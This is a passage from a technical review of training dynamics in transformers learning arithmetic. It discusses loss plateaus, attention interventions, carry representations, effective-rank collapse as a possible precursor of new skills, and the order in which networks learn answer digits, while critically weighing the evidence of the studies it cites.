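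$$h^* = h - \frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For comparison they removed random directions, which changed accuracy on addition and multiplication by a few tenths of a percentage point at most.

| Task | Feature removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | 100% | 58.8% |
| Addition, 32 bits | carry | 100% | 49.6% |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | 100% | 24.9% |
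| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of first number | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of first number | 100% | 7.0% |
| Addition, 64 bits | next bit of first number | 100% | 93.6% |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 76.8% | 56.4% |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | next bit of first number | 76.8% | 76.8% |

The networks clearly relied on the carry direction, but removing it did only modest damage to any one bit. In 16-bit addition the average loss rose to about 0.03 per token, or a probability of about 97% on the right bit. The accuracies appear to count whole answers, and a 97% chance on each of 17 bits gives about a 60% chance of a fully correct answer. A network with no information about carries would get almost no 16-bit sums right, so the information must have remained elsewhere or been recovered in later layers. The results for the first number are harder to explain. Every network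 needs that bit, yet removing the probe's direction for it had no effect at 16 bits and severely damaged performance at 32. Presumably the network used that direction in some cases, while in others it was only a spare copy.

Naidu and colleagues removed the quiet features from finished networks and didn't suppress them during the plateau. Their experiment therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that the features are "causally related to the eventual sharp drop in loss".

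### Attention moves before the loss

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, did intervene during training. In their main task, a moving sum, the network reads 16 numbers between 1 and 16, copies the first, and then writes the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the list starts 5, 9, 14, 3, the answer starts 5, 14, 6, 0. There are about 18 billion billion possible lists, and each training step used 256 new ones, so memorisation played no part. The network had one layer and one attention head.

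The loss stayed on a plateau for roughly the first 150 steps and then dropped. Gopalani and Hu describe four things that happened before the drop:

- **The network learned the easy part.** It soon got the first number right, which only requires copying.
- **Its outputs repeated.** Within about 50 steps, around 80% of its outputs equalled the next one. In correct answers this happens about 6% of the time.
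- **Its hidden states became nearly parallel.** They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Leaving out the first position, the average similarity between hidden states at different answer positions rose to about 0.95. This happened after the attention layer. The vectors that went into it had not converged.
- **Attention shifted towards the right numbers.** To write 14 in the example, the network should attend to 5 and 9 and nothing else. Gopalani and Hu added up the absolute attention weights on the correct positions and divided by the total over all positions. This share rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over the run.

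The attention share rose more gradually than the accuracy. Between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely fell, the attention share increased noticeably, while repetition and the similarity of the hidden states declined.

They found much the same on ordinary addition of numbers with up to four digits. The network wrote the lowest digit first, and it learned the last token, the leading 0 or 1, early. This token has only two possible values, and the leading digits of the two numbers usually determine it. For example, if they are 9 and 8, the token is 1. After the drop, the network attended to the digits it needed for each place, and somewhat less to the digits next to them.

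### Handing the network the right attention pattern

If the loss plateaus because attention is learned slowly, strengthening attention to the correct positions should shorten the plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this by multiplying the attention weights at those positions by a constant c during training. With c = 10 from the first step, the network learned the task sooner, and the similarity between hidden states peaked only briefly, at about 0.6 instead of 0.95. Starting the intervention at step 25, 50 or 75 made the similarity fall immediately. Weakening attention to the correct positions, with c = 0.2 or 0.5, made the plateau last much longer, and the outputs kept repeating throughout.

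In a second experiment, they took the attention weights and embeddings from a trained network, froze them, and trained the remaining parts from scratch. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they instead froze the trained feed-forward block, or the trained embeddings and output layer. So whether the plateau disappears depends on which trained parts the network starts with.

This is much stronger evidence of cause than removing a feature from a finished network, though the comparison somewhat favors attention. Correct attention is immediately useful to an untrained feed-forward block, but a perfect block is of little use while attention is giving it the wrong numbers. Some speedup was also certain, because the intervention supplies part of the solution. The experiments show that the network then learns the rest in very little time.

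*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on other tasks. In one, the network reads 16 bits and writes 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. Answer bits in binary addition follow the same rule, but here the network has to discover which three bits count. The loss fell in a series of sudden drops, and the network learned one output bit at each drop. When Baherwani and colleagues strengthened attention to the right bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost instantly.

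In their other task, the network predicts rows of coloured cells, and each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows led to longer plateaus, although the rule was no harder. With 512 cells per row, no network made progress in 10,000 steps. When attention was given help, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the network spends the plateau searching for the right positions, and that a longer context makes the search harder. This partly explains why attention takes so long to learn, a question Gopalani and Hu left open. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) also reports that attention can lag behind the output layer.

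### Several skills in a repeated order

A task may need several skills that a network learns at different times. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained a four-layer transformer on arithmetic whose symbols change meaning between sequences. The sums come from finite groups, which are finite sets with an operation much like adding hours on a clock. Most of the groups in training were such clocks, with 3 to 10 hours. The letter k might stand for two o'clock in one sequence and seven o'clock in the next. Each sequence contains 200 facts such as "kb = i", and the network has to work out new ones from those it has read. Fourier features for particular numbers would be useless because no letter has a fixed number.

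Todd and colleagues tested each skill separately at successive checkpoints, with 128 problems per skill. The skills arrived in this order:

1. The network learned where the equals signs and commas go. The loss dropped sharply.
2. It learned that an answer must come from the same group as the letters in the question. It also began to favour those two letters as answers. This is a good strategy when one of them is the identity, the element that works like zero and leaves the other unchanged. But the network couldn't yet tell which of the two was the identity, so it got about 50% of such questions right.
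3. It learned to copy an answer from earlier in the sequence, with another sharp drop in the loss. It then learned to use "bk = i" to answer "kb =".
4. It learned to pick out the identity, and to rule out answers that other facts had already used up. If kb = i, for example, then k combined with any other letter can't also be i. These two skills improved gradually and together.
5. Last, it learned to chain facts together, but only partly. The finished network got about 60% of these problems right.

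The same stages recurred with other random starting weights and other settings. In the 16-bit task of Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, networks learned the output bits in a different order each time. Those bits are equally hard and don't depend on one another, whereas the later skills in the algebra task seem to build on earlier ones. Todd and colleagues found that one head of the finished network raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity. Raising both letters' scores alone gives 50% accuracy, and lowering the identity's score accounts for the rest. Todd and colleagues suspect that identity questions and elimination improve together because both require the network to lower the scores of wrong candidates.

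Whether a gain counts as sudden also depends on how finely you divide the task. Todd and colleagues report an abrupt rise in accuracy on questions that copying can't answer, yet the main skills for such questions (step 4) rise gradually in their other curves. All of these curves measure performance, and they traced the heads only in the finished network, so the experiment establishes the order in which the skills develop but not when the internal changes behind them occur.

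### Signals of one skill and signals of any plateau

Parallel hidden states don't show that a model is about to learn a particular skill, even though they appear early and are easy to measure. Gopalani and Hu trained a network on a task in which the correct answer repeats the first number 16 times. The loss had no noticeable plateau, yet the similarity between hidden states reached about 0.5 after a single training step. Their explanation is that repetitive output is the easiest thing for a transformer to learn, so training produces it first whether or not the task requires it.

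Language models go through the same stage. In four Pythia models of different sizes, the average similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest public checkpoint, and about 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu measured this on the models' answers to general science questions. The rise and fall is a feature of early training, and there is no reason to think it signals a gain in arithmetic in particular.

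Readable carries and attention to the right digits are much more specific, because researchers define them by the solution to one task, but they don't guarantee that the gain will follow. Most of Naidu and colleagues' probe results come from separate runs with different amounts of computation. When some of the smaller runs ended, a probe could partly read the carries, but the loss on the answers had not begun to fall. The probe could also mislead in the runs with the most computation, where its loss rose again although the networks had mastered the task, perhaps because they had come to represent the carry differently. Neither Naidu and colleagues nor Gopalani and Hu tried to forecast the step at which the loss would drop.

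### Looking without knowing the solution

These signals would be hard to use on an unfamiliar skill. A carry probe requires the researcher to guess that the network will use carries, and the attention share and the interventions both require a list of the correct positions.

Baherwani and colleagues used a measure that needs no such list, the entropy of a head's attention weights, which is high when the head spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few tokens. In the 16-bit task, the entropy of two heads fell sharply as the loss dropped suddenly, so the measure gave no advance warning of the gain. Their attention was roughly uniform before the drop and concentrated afterwards on the three bits that determine one output bit. Entropy also can't show whether a head attends to the right tokens, because a head that concentrated on the wrong ones would have low entropy too.

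*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method that splits the change in loss on each token according to the direction in which the weights moved. For example, if the weights move by 0.1 along some direction between two checkpoints, and the loss on a token falls at a rate of 2 per unit along it, that movement accounts for a fall of about 0.2 on that token. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Adding up these amounts over training gives a curve for every token and every direction. A clustering program then groups the tokens whose curves change at the same time, without any labels.

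One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but missed carrying. Only 51% of the tokens in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. About a third of the POLCA groups also improved suddenly after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened, but none of the groups from the ordinary loss curves did.

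Carrying therefore left a trace that a program could find without being told to look for it, but Kangaslahti and colleagues needed their own labels to identify which group represented carries, and the 97% figure comes from the purest of many groups. POLCA also needs a complete set of checkpoints, so in this form it can explain a run only after the fact. The researchers measured their arithmetic network, which had 9 million weights, every 20 steps. They say the two main obstacles to using the method on larger models are the frequency of checkpoints and the computation needed to find the directions. For most of a Pythia run, the public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

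## Eight tasks tracked together: does a collapse in representations come first?

Researchers can measure effective rank without knowing how a network solves a task. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa tested whether it could also be used to predict a skill before it appears. Hidden states collapsed into a few directions and then spread out again before the networks started getting hard problems right. This order is weaker evidence than it seems, because the collapse happens near the start of training whatever the network later learns.

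### Eight tasks in one network

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each network learned eight tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty. The four easy tasks were copying digits, reversing them, comparing two numbers, and telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The four hard tasks were addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication. The networks read and wrote numbers one character at a time, and a program generated the problems during training.

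Billa saved a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000, and every 2,000 after that. The steps below, for the five smaller model sizes, come from an appendix table that uses a threshold of 50% accuracy at five checkpoints in a row, instead of Billa's usual three. Both rules count the skill as starting at the first of those checkpoints, so they give different steps only if accuracy falls back below 50%.

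| Task | 405,000 | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, one digit | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 |
| Addition, two digits | 6,000 | 8,500 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Addition, three digits | 12,000 | 16,000 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| x mod p, p from 2 to 7 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| x mod p, p from 7 to 13 | 8,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
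| x mod p, p from 13 to 23 | 16,000 | 12,000 | 8,800 | 5,300 | 4,500 |
| Multiplication, 1 × 1 digit | 6,500 | 8,000 | 7,000 | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| Multiplication, 1 × 2 digits | 19,000 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| Multiplication, 2 × 2 digits | 44,500 | 56,000 | 47,500 | 44,500 | 40,000 |

Every network learned copying, reversing and comparing by step 600. Size made little difference to how soon they learned the hardest multiplication problems. The 85-million network has about 210 times as many weights as the smallest one but learned them only 10% sooner, and the 1.8-million network was the slowest. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, though, because the 25-million and 85-million networks had a peak learning rate one third that of the others.

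The three kinds of arithmetic also differ in how much a network could memorise. Each training step used 64 problems, spread evenly over 24 combinations of task and level, so a network saw fewer than three problems from each combination per step. By step 12,000, the smallest network had seen about 32,000 three-digit sums, or 4% of the 810,000 possible, so it must have learned something general about addition. In the modular task, the network reads a number x and a modulus p and gives the remainder, and x is never more than ten times p. The hardest level has only about 720 questions, and the smallest network had seen each about 59 times when it reached 50%, so it could have memorised the answers.

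### The collapse and its floor

Billa measured effective rank separately on problems from each task. It collapsed between steps 200 and 1,000 and then recovered. The lowest value, which Billa calls the floor, averaged about 2.0 for modular arithmetic, 5.3 for multiplication and 6.2 for sorting. The floor for modular arithmetic hardly changed with network size, but larger networks had higher floors on the other two tasks. Effective rank had climbed back to between 8 and 12 before the networks acquired addition, and past 15 before they acquired multiplication.

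The collapse was greatest near the output. In the 25-million network, effective rank on modular arithmetic was 14.8 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. The last layer had the lower value in all 32 combinations of task and size that Billa compared. Later in training, the middle layers recovered but the last layer stayed compressed. Billa describes this as a collapse that spreads from the top down, and suggests that training settles the output representations first and adjusts the middle layers afterwards. However, the first-layer and last-layer values come from the same moment, the lowest point of the collapse, so they show that the last layer collapsed furthest but not whether it collapsed first.

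A simpler explanation is that the networks began by giving repetitive answers. Gopalani and Hu found that hidden states become nearly parallel while a network's outputs repeat. Nearly parallel vectors have a low effective rank, and this drop in rank should be strongest close to the output.

### Is the floor of 2 a circle?

Billa links the floor of 2 to the Fourier circuit for modular addition. Remainders can be placed on a circle, which takes two dimensions, so two might be the fewest a network can use to do the task.

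However, Nanda and colleagues' network added two numbers with one fixed modulus, whereas Billa's networks take one number and reduce it by any of several moduli. Even for modular addition, two directions would be too few. Nanda and colleagues' networks used three to five frequencies, each with its own circle, which makes six to ten directions. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained 29 such transformers to add modulo 97 until they generalised. The embeddings used about four frequencies, and removing all but about eight directions from the embedding weights did not reduce accuracy. Billa measured hidden states rather than weights, but hidden states that hold four circles of similar size would also have an effective rank of about eight.

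The timing doesn't fit either. When effective rank reached its floor, the networks could do only the easiest level of the modular task. They learned the other two levels later, between steps 2,500 and 16,000, so a solution to those levels can hardly have determined the floor.

An effective rank of 2 also doesn't have to mean two directions. If one direction has 87% of the singular-value total and ten others have 1.3% each, the effective rank is 1.99. One would expect that pattern from a network that gives nearly the same answer to every input. In the 1.8-million-parameter network, the last layer's value was 1.7, lower than a single evenly filled circle would give. The floor may well reflect something about the modular task, such as its small set of answers, but the evidence for a circle is weak.

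### Probes that succeed early

Billa also trained linear probes on the hidden states. The probes detected information about the answer before the networks could produce it, which resembles Naidu and colleagues' result for carries. But Billa scored the probes on single tokens and the networks on whole answers, and this difference alone can make the probes appear to succeed earlier.

If a network gets each digit of a four-digit answer right 84% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets 50% of whole answers right and only just counts as having acquired the skill. A probe exactly as good as the network's own output would already score 84% per digit, and would have passed 50% when the network was getting only 6% of whole answers right. Showing that information was present but unused would require comparing the probe with the network's accuracy on the same tokens.

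Some of the probes also succeeded on untrained networks, where success cannot reflect learning. A probe's improvement over its score at step 0 is therefore more informative than its score alone.

### Five measures compared

For the smallest network, Billa compared effective rank with four other measures. Two of them, the effective rank of the Fisher matrix (built from the gradients of single examples) and the rank of the gradient covariance, count the directions in which the loss would push the weights. The other two are the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights, and the local learning coefficient.

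| Measure | Share of cases in which it changed before the skill | Time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of hidden states | 86% | 1 second |
| Effective rank of the Fisher matrix | about 62% | 85 seconds |
| Rank of the gradient covariance | about 50% | 15 seconds |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 17% | 30 seconds |
| Local learning coefficient | 0% | 11 seconds |

Billa concludes that only effective rank reliably changes before the networks learn hard tasks. But the Fisher and gradient measures also changed before every hard task was learned, although their curves were noisy. Their lower overall rates therefore come from the easy tasks, which the networks learned within a few hundred steps. The Hessian may have done badly because Billa computed it for all tasks together, so one task's curvature could hide another's. The gradient covariance covered only the first 50,000 weights,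 which are mostly embeddings and early layers.

The local learning coefficient changed at the same time as accuracy in 23 of 24 cases and after it in the other. Cullen and colleagues, by contrast, found that it peaked before networks generalised on modular addition. Billa's explanation is that a network learning eight tasks at once has a loss landscape that mixes them all. In one of the figure captions in Billa's paper, the coefficient rises with accuracy, but the text describes its movement differently. This inconsistency makes the result hard to compare with the modular-addition work, whose main finding was the shape of the curve.

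In an appendix, Billa gives the rule for deciding which change came first. He computes how much each curve changes from one checkpoint to the next, then shifts one series against the other by up to 20 checkpoints in either direction to find the strongest correlation. The measure counts as a precursor if the best shift puts it first and the correlation is stronger than 0.3. Since 20 of the 41 possible shifts put it first, an unrelated measure could pass by luck in up to half of all cases, but leading on every hard task is clearly better than luck.

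However, the twenty checkpoints that the rule covers don't always include the collapse. They span 2,000 steps early in training and 10,000 steps between steps 10,000 and 50,000. The networks learned to multiply two-digit numbers at step 40,000 or later, so any lead that the rule finds for this task must come from a change after the collapse, perhaps the recovery.

### An early change comes before every late skill

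The collapse is over by about step 1,000, so it comes before any skill learned later, whether at step 3,000 or step 56,000. Seeing it on multiplication problems does not help predict when the network will learn to multiply, or whether it ever will.

Billa's training program raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, a common procedure called warm-up. Warm-up also ended before any network learned addition or multiplication. If coming first were enough to make something a precursor, the end of warm-up would qualify, even though it has nothing to do with multiplication in particular. Warm-up may be part of the reason for the collapse, though nobody has shown this. Li and colleagues found an early collapse in ordinary language models that also coincided with warm-up. They measured it on general web text, and the models' output during it was repetitive and ignored the context.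 Because the collapse appears on both web text and sums, it is probably a general feature of early training.

Billa acknowledges part of this problem and calls the collapse universal, but argues that a precursor is detectable only when a task is hard relative to the network's capacity. Across all tasks, effective rank changed first in 86% of cases in the smallest network but in only 25% in the 25-million-parameter network. For hard tasks alone, the figures were 100% and 75%. Billa suggests that a capable network learns an easy task so fast that the geometry and the skill change together.

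Timing alone would produce the same pattern. The smallest network learned the parity of eight bits at step 19,000, and the next size up learned it at step 800. If the collapse happens in the first thousand steps in both, the smallest network has a gap of at least 18,000 steps between the collapse and learning the task, and the larger one has none. That difference would come entirely from when each network learned the task, so the claim that hard tasks have a precursor would mean little more than that hard tasks take longer to learn.

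Whether the collapse comes first also depends on the score used. The smallest network acquired one-digit addition at step 4,000, as measured by accuracy. If log-probability improves earlier by the usual factor of 3 to 15, the midpoint of its gain falls between steps 270 and 1,330, and the collapse would overlap with the gain instead of preceding it. For two-digit multiplication, the midpoint would still come after the collapse.

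The recovery is a more promising candidate because it lasts much longer and differs between tasks, but its speed didn't predict the order in which a network learned its tasks. Billa found a correlation of 0.74 between the size of the recovery and when a task was learned. He attributes this to the recovery's steady growth, since a recovery that grows steadily will always be larger by the time the network learns a slower task.

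### Can effective rank predict the order?

A useful early measurement should at least predict the order in which a network learns tasks. Billa tested whether effective rank at its lowest point predicted which of two tasks the network would learn first. When one task was easy and the other hard, the prediction was right 88% of the time. This adds little, since it is easy to guess that a network will learn copying before multiplication. When both tasks were easy, the prediction was right only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

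For pairs of hard tasks, effective rank gave the right order 78% of the time, but Billa attributes most of this to the extremes, with multiplication the slowest and sorting the quickest. That pattern didn't hold in the smallest network, which learned addition before sorting at each level. Effective rank doesn't reliably order the tasks in between.

The most telling test used pairs of tasks whose order reverses between network sizes. In the smallest network, the gain in three-digit addition came at step 12,000 and the gain in the hardest modular level at step 16,000. In the next size up, those two steps are swapped. A measure could predict such reversals only if it reflected the progress of a particular network, rather than just how hard a task is in general. Effective rank got the direction right 26% of the time. Billa also tried 12 other geometric signals as warnings, and none of the 13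 came first in more than 69% of cases across all sizes. Billa concludes that none of the geometric measures tested can make the fine-grained forecast that would be useful in practice.

### The same measurements on Pythia

Billa then repeated the measurements on Pythia. The test sets covered general text, logic, word meaning, facts, grammar, learning from examples in the prompt, and arithmetic. For the 160-million-parameter and 410-million-parameter models, Billa used all 154 public checkpoints.

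The collapse appeared again on all seven sets, with effective rank falling by 50–75% and reaching its minimum between about steps 32 and 256. But effective rank gave no consistent warning of a gain on any set, including arithmetic. In the 160-million-parameter model, it changed after performance did, and in the 410-million-parameter model, the order varied between sets.

The 2.8-billion-parameter model is more relevant to sudden gains because it improves abruptly at arithmetic near step 65,000. Billa examined 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000. Effective rank fell steadily on all seven sets over those steps, which matches the late compression that Li and colleagues describe in whole models. Nothing distinguished arithmetic from the other sets around the time of its gain.

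Billa gives two reasons for the negative result. The test sets had only 16 to 200 examples, so the estimates were noisy. Also, Pythia never trained on the test problems as separate tasks, whereas the small networks trained on exactly the kinds of problem that Billa used to measure them. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second is a serious restriction, because the language models whose skills people want to forecast are nearly always trained as Pythia was.

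The one remaining positive result comes from a logical deduction task, where the geometric change in the 2.8-billion model came about 49,000 steps before the skill. Billa takes this as a sign that the pattern from small networks persists in a larger model when the task is hard enough. But the same gap would also appear if the representations collapsed near step 1,000 and the score crossed its threshold near step 50,000 for unrelated reasons.

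It is also unclear what the score means. Each logical deduction problem in BIG-Bench involves working out the order of a few objects from clues. *FSLI* (2025), which tests a rule-based solver on these problems, reports 300 with three objects, 500 with five and 700 with seven. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93% with three objects to 57% with seven. Billa doesn't say which kind Pythia was tested on. If each problem offers as many options as objects, guessing gives 33% with three objects and 14% with seven, so the same score could mean very different things. In any case, a single task in a single training run is weak evidence.

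### What would make a stronger test

Billa acknowledges that the study establishes the order of events but not their cause. Testing whether the collapse affects a particular skill would require training runs in which that skill emerges at different times while the rest of training stays much the same.

One could do this with Billa's own set-up by randomly choosing, for each run, when multiplication problems first appear or how often they appear. Suppose they first appear at step 20,000. If effective rank on multiplication problems still reaches its minimum before step 1,000, that collapse is a general effect of training. If a second collapse follows their introduction, and its timing predicts when the network learns to multiply, the case for a precursor becomes much stronger. Other runs should make multiplication impossible to learn, for instance by giving random answers to every problem,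 so that any signal that also appears in those runs can be identified as a false alarm.

Slowing all of training is less informative. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) varied the learning rate on SCAN, a task that turns simple commands into sequences of actions, and this moved grokking from about step 1,700 to about step 115,000. A measure called the commutator defect rose before grokking in all 11 runs where a rise was detectable, and the gap between the two was longer in slower runs. The rise came at about step 800 in the fastest setting (47% of the time to grokking) and about step 3,000 in the slowest (2.6%). Grokking was therefore delayed by a factor of nearly 70, but the rise by a factor of only about 4. The gap is long in slow runs mostly because the rise stays early, which is the same weakness as in the collapse.

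Comparison with failed runs can change how useful a signal looks. Mehendale and Chopra included seven transformers that memorised their sums but never generalised. A measure of how periodic the embeddings are rose before the gain in nearly every successful run, but it also rose in all seven failures. The 29 successful networks had all memorised their training sums by step 250 but reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. The steepest fall in the effective rank of their weights closely tracked when they reached that accuracy, coming about 900 steps later on average, so it is specific to the gain but too late to be used to predict it.

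They also forced some of the weights to have low rank from the start, by writing a weight matrix as a product of two thinner ones. In the transformers, this never made generalisation reliably faster and often prevented it. In a simpler network, factoring the matrix into two without limiting its rank made generalisation seven to eight times faster. Without that comparison, low rank would have seemed to cause the speedup. The same caution applies to Kazanskii's penalty on the geometry of hidden states.

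*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a successful test on a skill other than arithmetic. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random start and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. The signal was the formation of an attention head that attends to the preceding token, a known part of the mechanism. When this head formed predicted the order in which the runs learned the skill almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), with a median of 975 steps' notice. A threshold on the training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

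Howe also trained 15 networks that couldn't learn the skill, and the signal did not appear in any of them. It failed in a harder test, which used an artificial language where looking at the preceding token was useful for a different reason. There, the head formed in all ten networks that couldn't learn the skill. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring a small improvement in behaviour at the same checkpoint. Across 80 runs with different settings, the signal appeared about 84% of the way to the skill, and this proportion held in new runs for which Howe had fixed the prediction in advance. Billa's collapse does not come at a consistent proportion of the time to a skill. By step 1,000, the smallest network was 17% of the way to two-digit addition and 2% of the way to two-digit multiplication.

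Howe tried to predict grokking without relying on knowledge of the mechanism, using a signal computed from the spectrum of the network's representations. The signal first seemed to appear 34,200 steps before grokking, but it then produced false alarms in new runs and turned out to respond mostly to Howe's own changes to the training. Effective rank is a signal of the same general type, and nobody has yet tested it comparably.

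van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 additional runs of Pythia, a family of language models trained on general text, with nine new random starts at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Baherwani and colleagues found that models of these sizes can learn to continue a repeated pattern early, late or never, depending on the random start. One could therefore check whether models that differ only in their random start learn earlier when their representations collapse earlier or more deeply. These models are probably too small for most multi-digit arithmetic, so the first such test would have to use a simpler skill.

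## Multi-digit arithmetic: answer order, carries and written steps

Billa's networks learned three-digit addition 5,500 to 11,000 training steps after one-digit addition. A longer sum has more digits to get right, and its carries can make one digit of the answer depend on distant digits of the question. How hard the carries are depends on the order in which the network writes the answer's digits and on whether it can write out intermediate steps first.

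### One sum in two orders

A language model normally writes a number from left to right, so it starts with the digit that may depend on all the others. Compare 358 + 641 = 999 with 358 + 642 = 1000. The questions differ only in their last digit, but the answers have no digit in common. Before writing anything, the model has to work out all of the following for the second sum:

1. In the units column, 8 + 2 = 10, so there is a carry.
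2. In the tens column, 5 + 4 = 9, which becomes 10 with the carry, so there is another carry.
3. In the hundreds column, 3 + 6 = 9, which also becomes 10.
4. The answer therefore has a fourth digit, and the first token is 1.

If the model writes the answer to 358 + 642 backwards, as 0001, it can work out one column per token. It writes 0 for 8 + 2, then 0 for 5 + 4 + 1, then 0 for 3 + 6 + 1, and finally the leftover 1. Each token requires at most two digits of the question and one carry.

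Long chains of carries are rare. A column passes a carry along only if its digits add to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs. For a random sum, looking one column to the right determines the carry 90% of the time, and looking two columns determines it 99% of the time. A network can therefore do well on average by looking only a column or two ahead and still fail on sums like 358 + 642.

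### A jump over training examples

In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how much the order of the answer's digits matters by training a transformer with 10.6 million weights to add numbers of up to three digits. They varied how many sums it trained on. With answers in the normal order, accuracy levelled off at a little over 85%, even with 10,000 sums. With reversed answers, the network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 sums. The reversed examples also had a marker at each end, which may explain part of the difference, because Lee and colleagues had noticed that such markers help.

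This jump appears as the training set gets larger, not over training steps. Each point on the curve is a separate, finished network, as with jumps across model sizes, so the curve doesn't show how suddenly any of them learned.

Lee and colleagues compared the jump with a known mathematical threshold. The sums of all pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 form a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. The table has rank 2, so every row is a combination of the same two rows. Row i is (0, 1, 2, …, 99) plus i times (1, 1, 1, …, 1). Any three rows and three columns cross in nine cells, and eight of those cells determine the ninth. An algorithm can fill in blanks this way, and each cell it fills may allow it to fill others. It soon gets stuck if it starts with too few known cells, but with somewhat more it completes the whole table. On two-digit sums, both this kind of algorithm and the transformer became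 almost perfect at about 1,500 known sums out of 10,000.

The transformer wasn't filling in a table, despite the striking match. If a number never appears in the training sums, its row and column are empty, and the algorithm can't recover them. When Lee and colleagues left out half of the numbers up to three digits, the network trained on reversed answers still correctly answered every test sum containing the missing numbers. When they left out only the digit 5 in the units place, its accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%. The network seems to have learned about digits in particular places instead of whole numbers.

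With written steps, the network needed fewer examples still. In the shorter format, the training text for 128 + 367 gave the answer digit and the carry for each column, starting with the units (5 and 1, then 9 and 0, then 4 and 0), followed by 495. The network needed 2,000 examples in this format to reach 100% accuracy, or 1,000 in a more detailed format, compared with over 4,000 bare sums with reversed answers. Counting examples overstates the benefit of written steps, since a worked example contains many more tokens than a bare sum. When Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the steps with random ones, the network needed more examples but still eventually reached full accuracy.

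### Which digits the network learns first

Reversed answers look less helpful when one counts training steps. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same design on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740, and tracked the errors in each digit. The network learned faster with the normal order, though its errors dropped more sharply with the reversed order. This shows that reversing the answer isn't always an advantage, but it doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues, who added two numbers and counted training examples rather than steps.

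The network learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, whether it wrote the answer forwards, backwards or in either of two scrambled orders. When it wrote the answer forwards, it learned the tens digit at about step 25,000 and the units digit at about step 40,000. This is surprising because the units digit depends on only four digits of the question and on no carry.

Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how much a single digit of the question helps predict each digit of the answer. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, a total above 2,000 becomes more likely, so the network can start improving on the thousands digit right away. No single digit helps with the units digit at first, because the other three numbers can shift it to any value. Once the network can partly predict which columns carry, a single digit becomes useful. With only two numbers, for example, if one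 ends in 7 and the units column produces no carry, the answer must end in 7, 8 or 9. Learning the higher digits, which depend on the carries, therefore helps the network start learning the lower ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the explanation by training a network that wrote its answers backwards, while ignoring its loss on the thousands digit. After 800,000 steps, it still got each of the other digits wrong about 90% of the time, no better than guessing. This is good evidence that learning one digit can depend on learning another. However, they looked only at the network's outputs, so they can't tell when it began to represent carries internally.

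Gopalani and Hu's addition network also learned the leading digit of the answer early. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without written steps. The networks learned the outermost digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. Apart from carries, each outermost digit depends on only one pair of digits in the question, while a middle digit can depend on four pairs and also receives the largest carries.

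Satariyan and colleagues also found where a trained network stores its carries. They put a space between all digits, which raised the share of correct products from 1% to 89% in the best run. The hidden state at the space before an answer digit held the carry into that column, a number from 0 to 30, as a position on a ring. For one middle column, they copied this hidden state from one multiplication into another whose column had the same total but a different carry. In up to 84% of cases, the answer digit changed to the one the new carry required. They examined the ring only in trained networks and left for future work whether it forms before the network learns the middle digits.

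### Carries learned after digits

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer network with three attention heads that added five-digit numbers and wrote the answers from left to right. It was trained on new sums at every step. Each answer digit had its own loss curve, and the network learned the first digit, which is always 0 or 1, much faster than the others.

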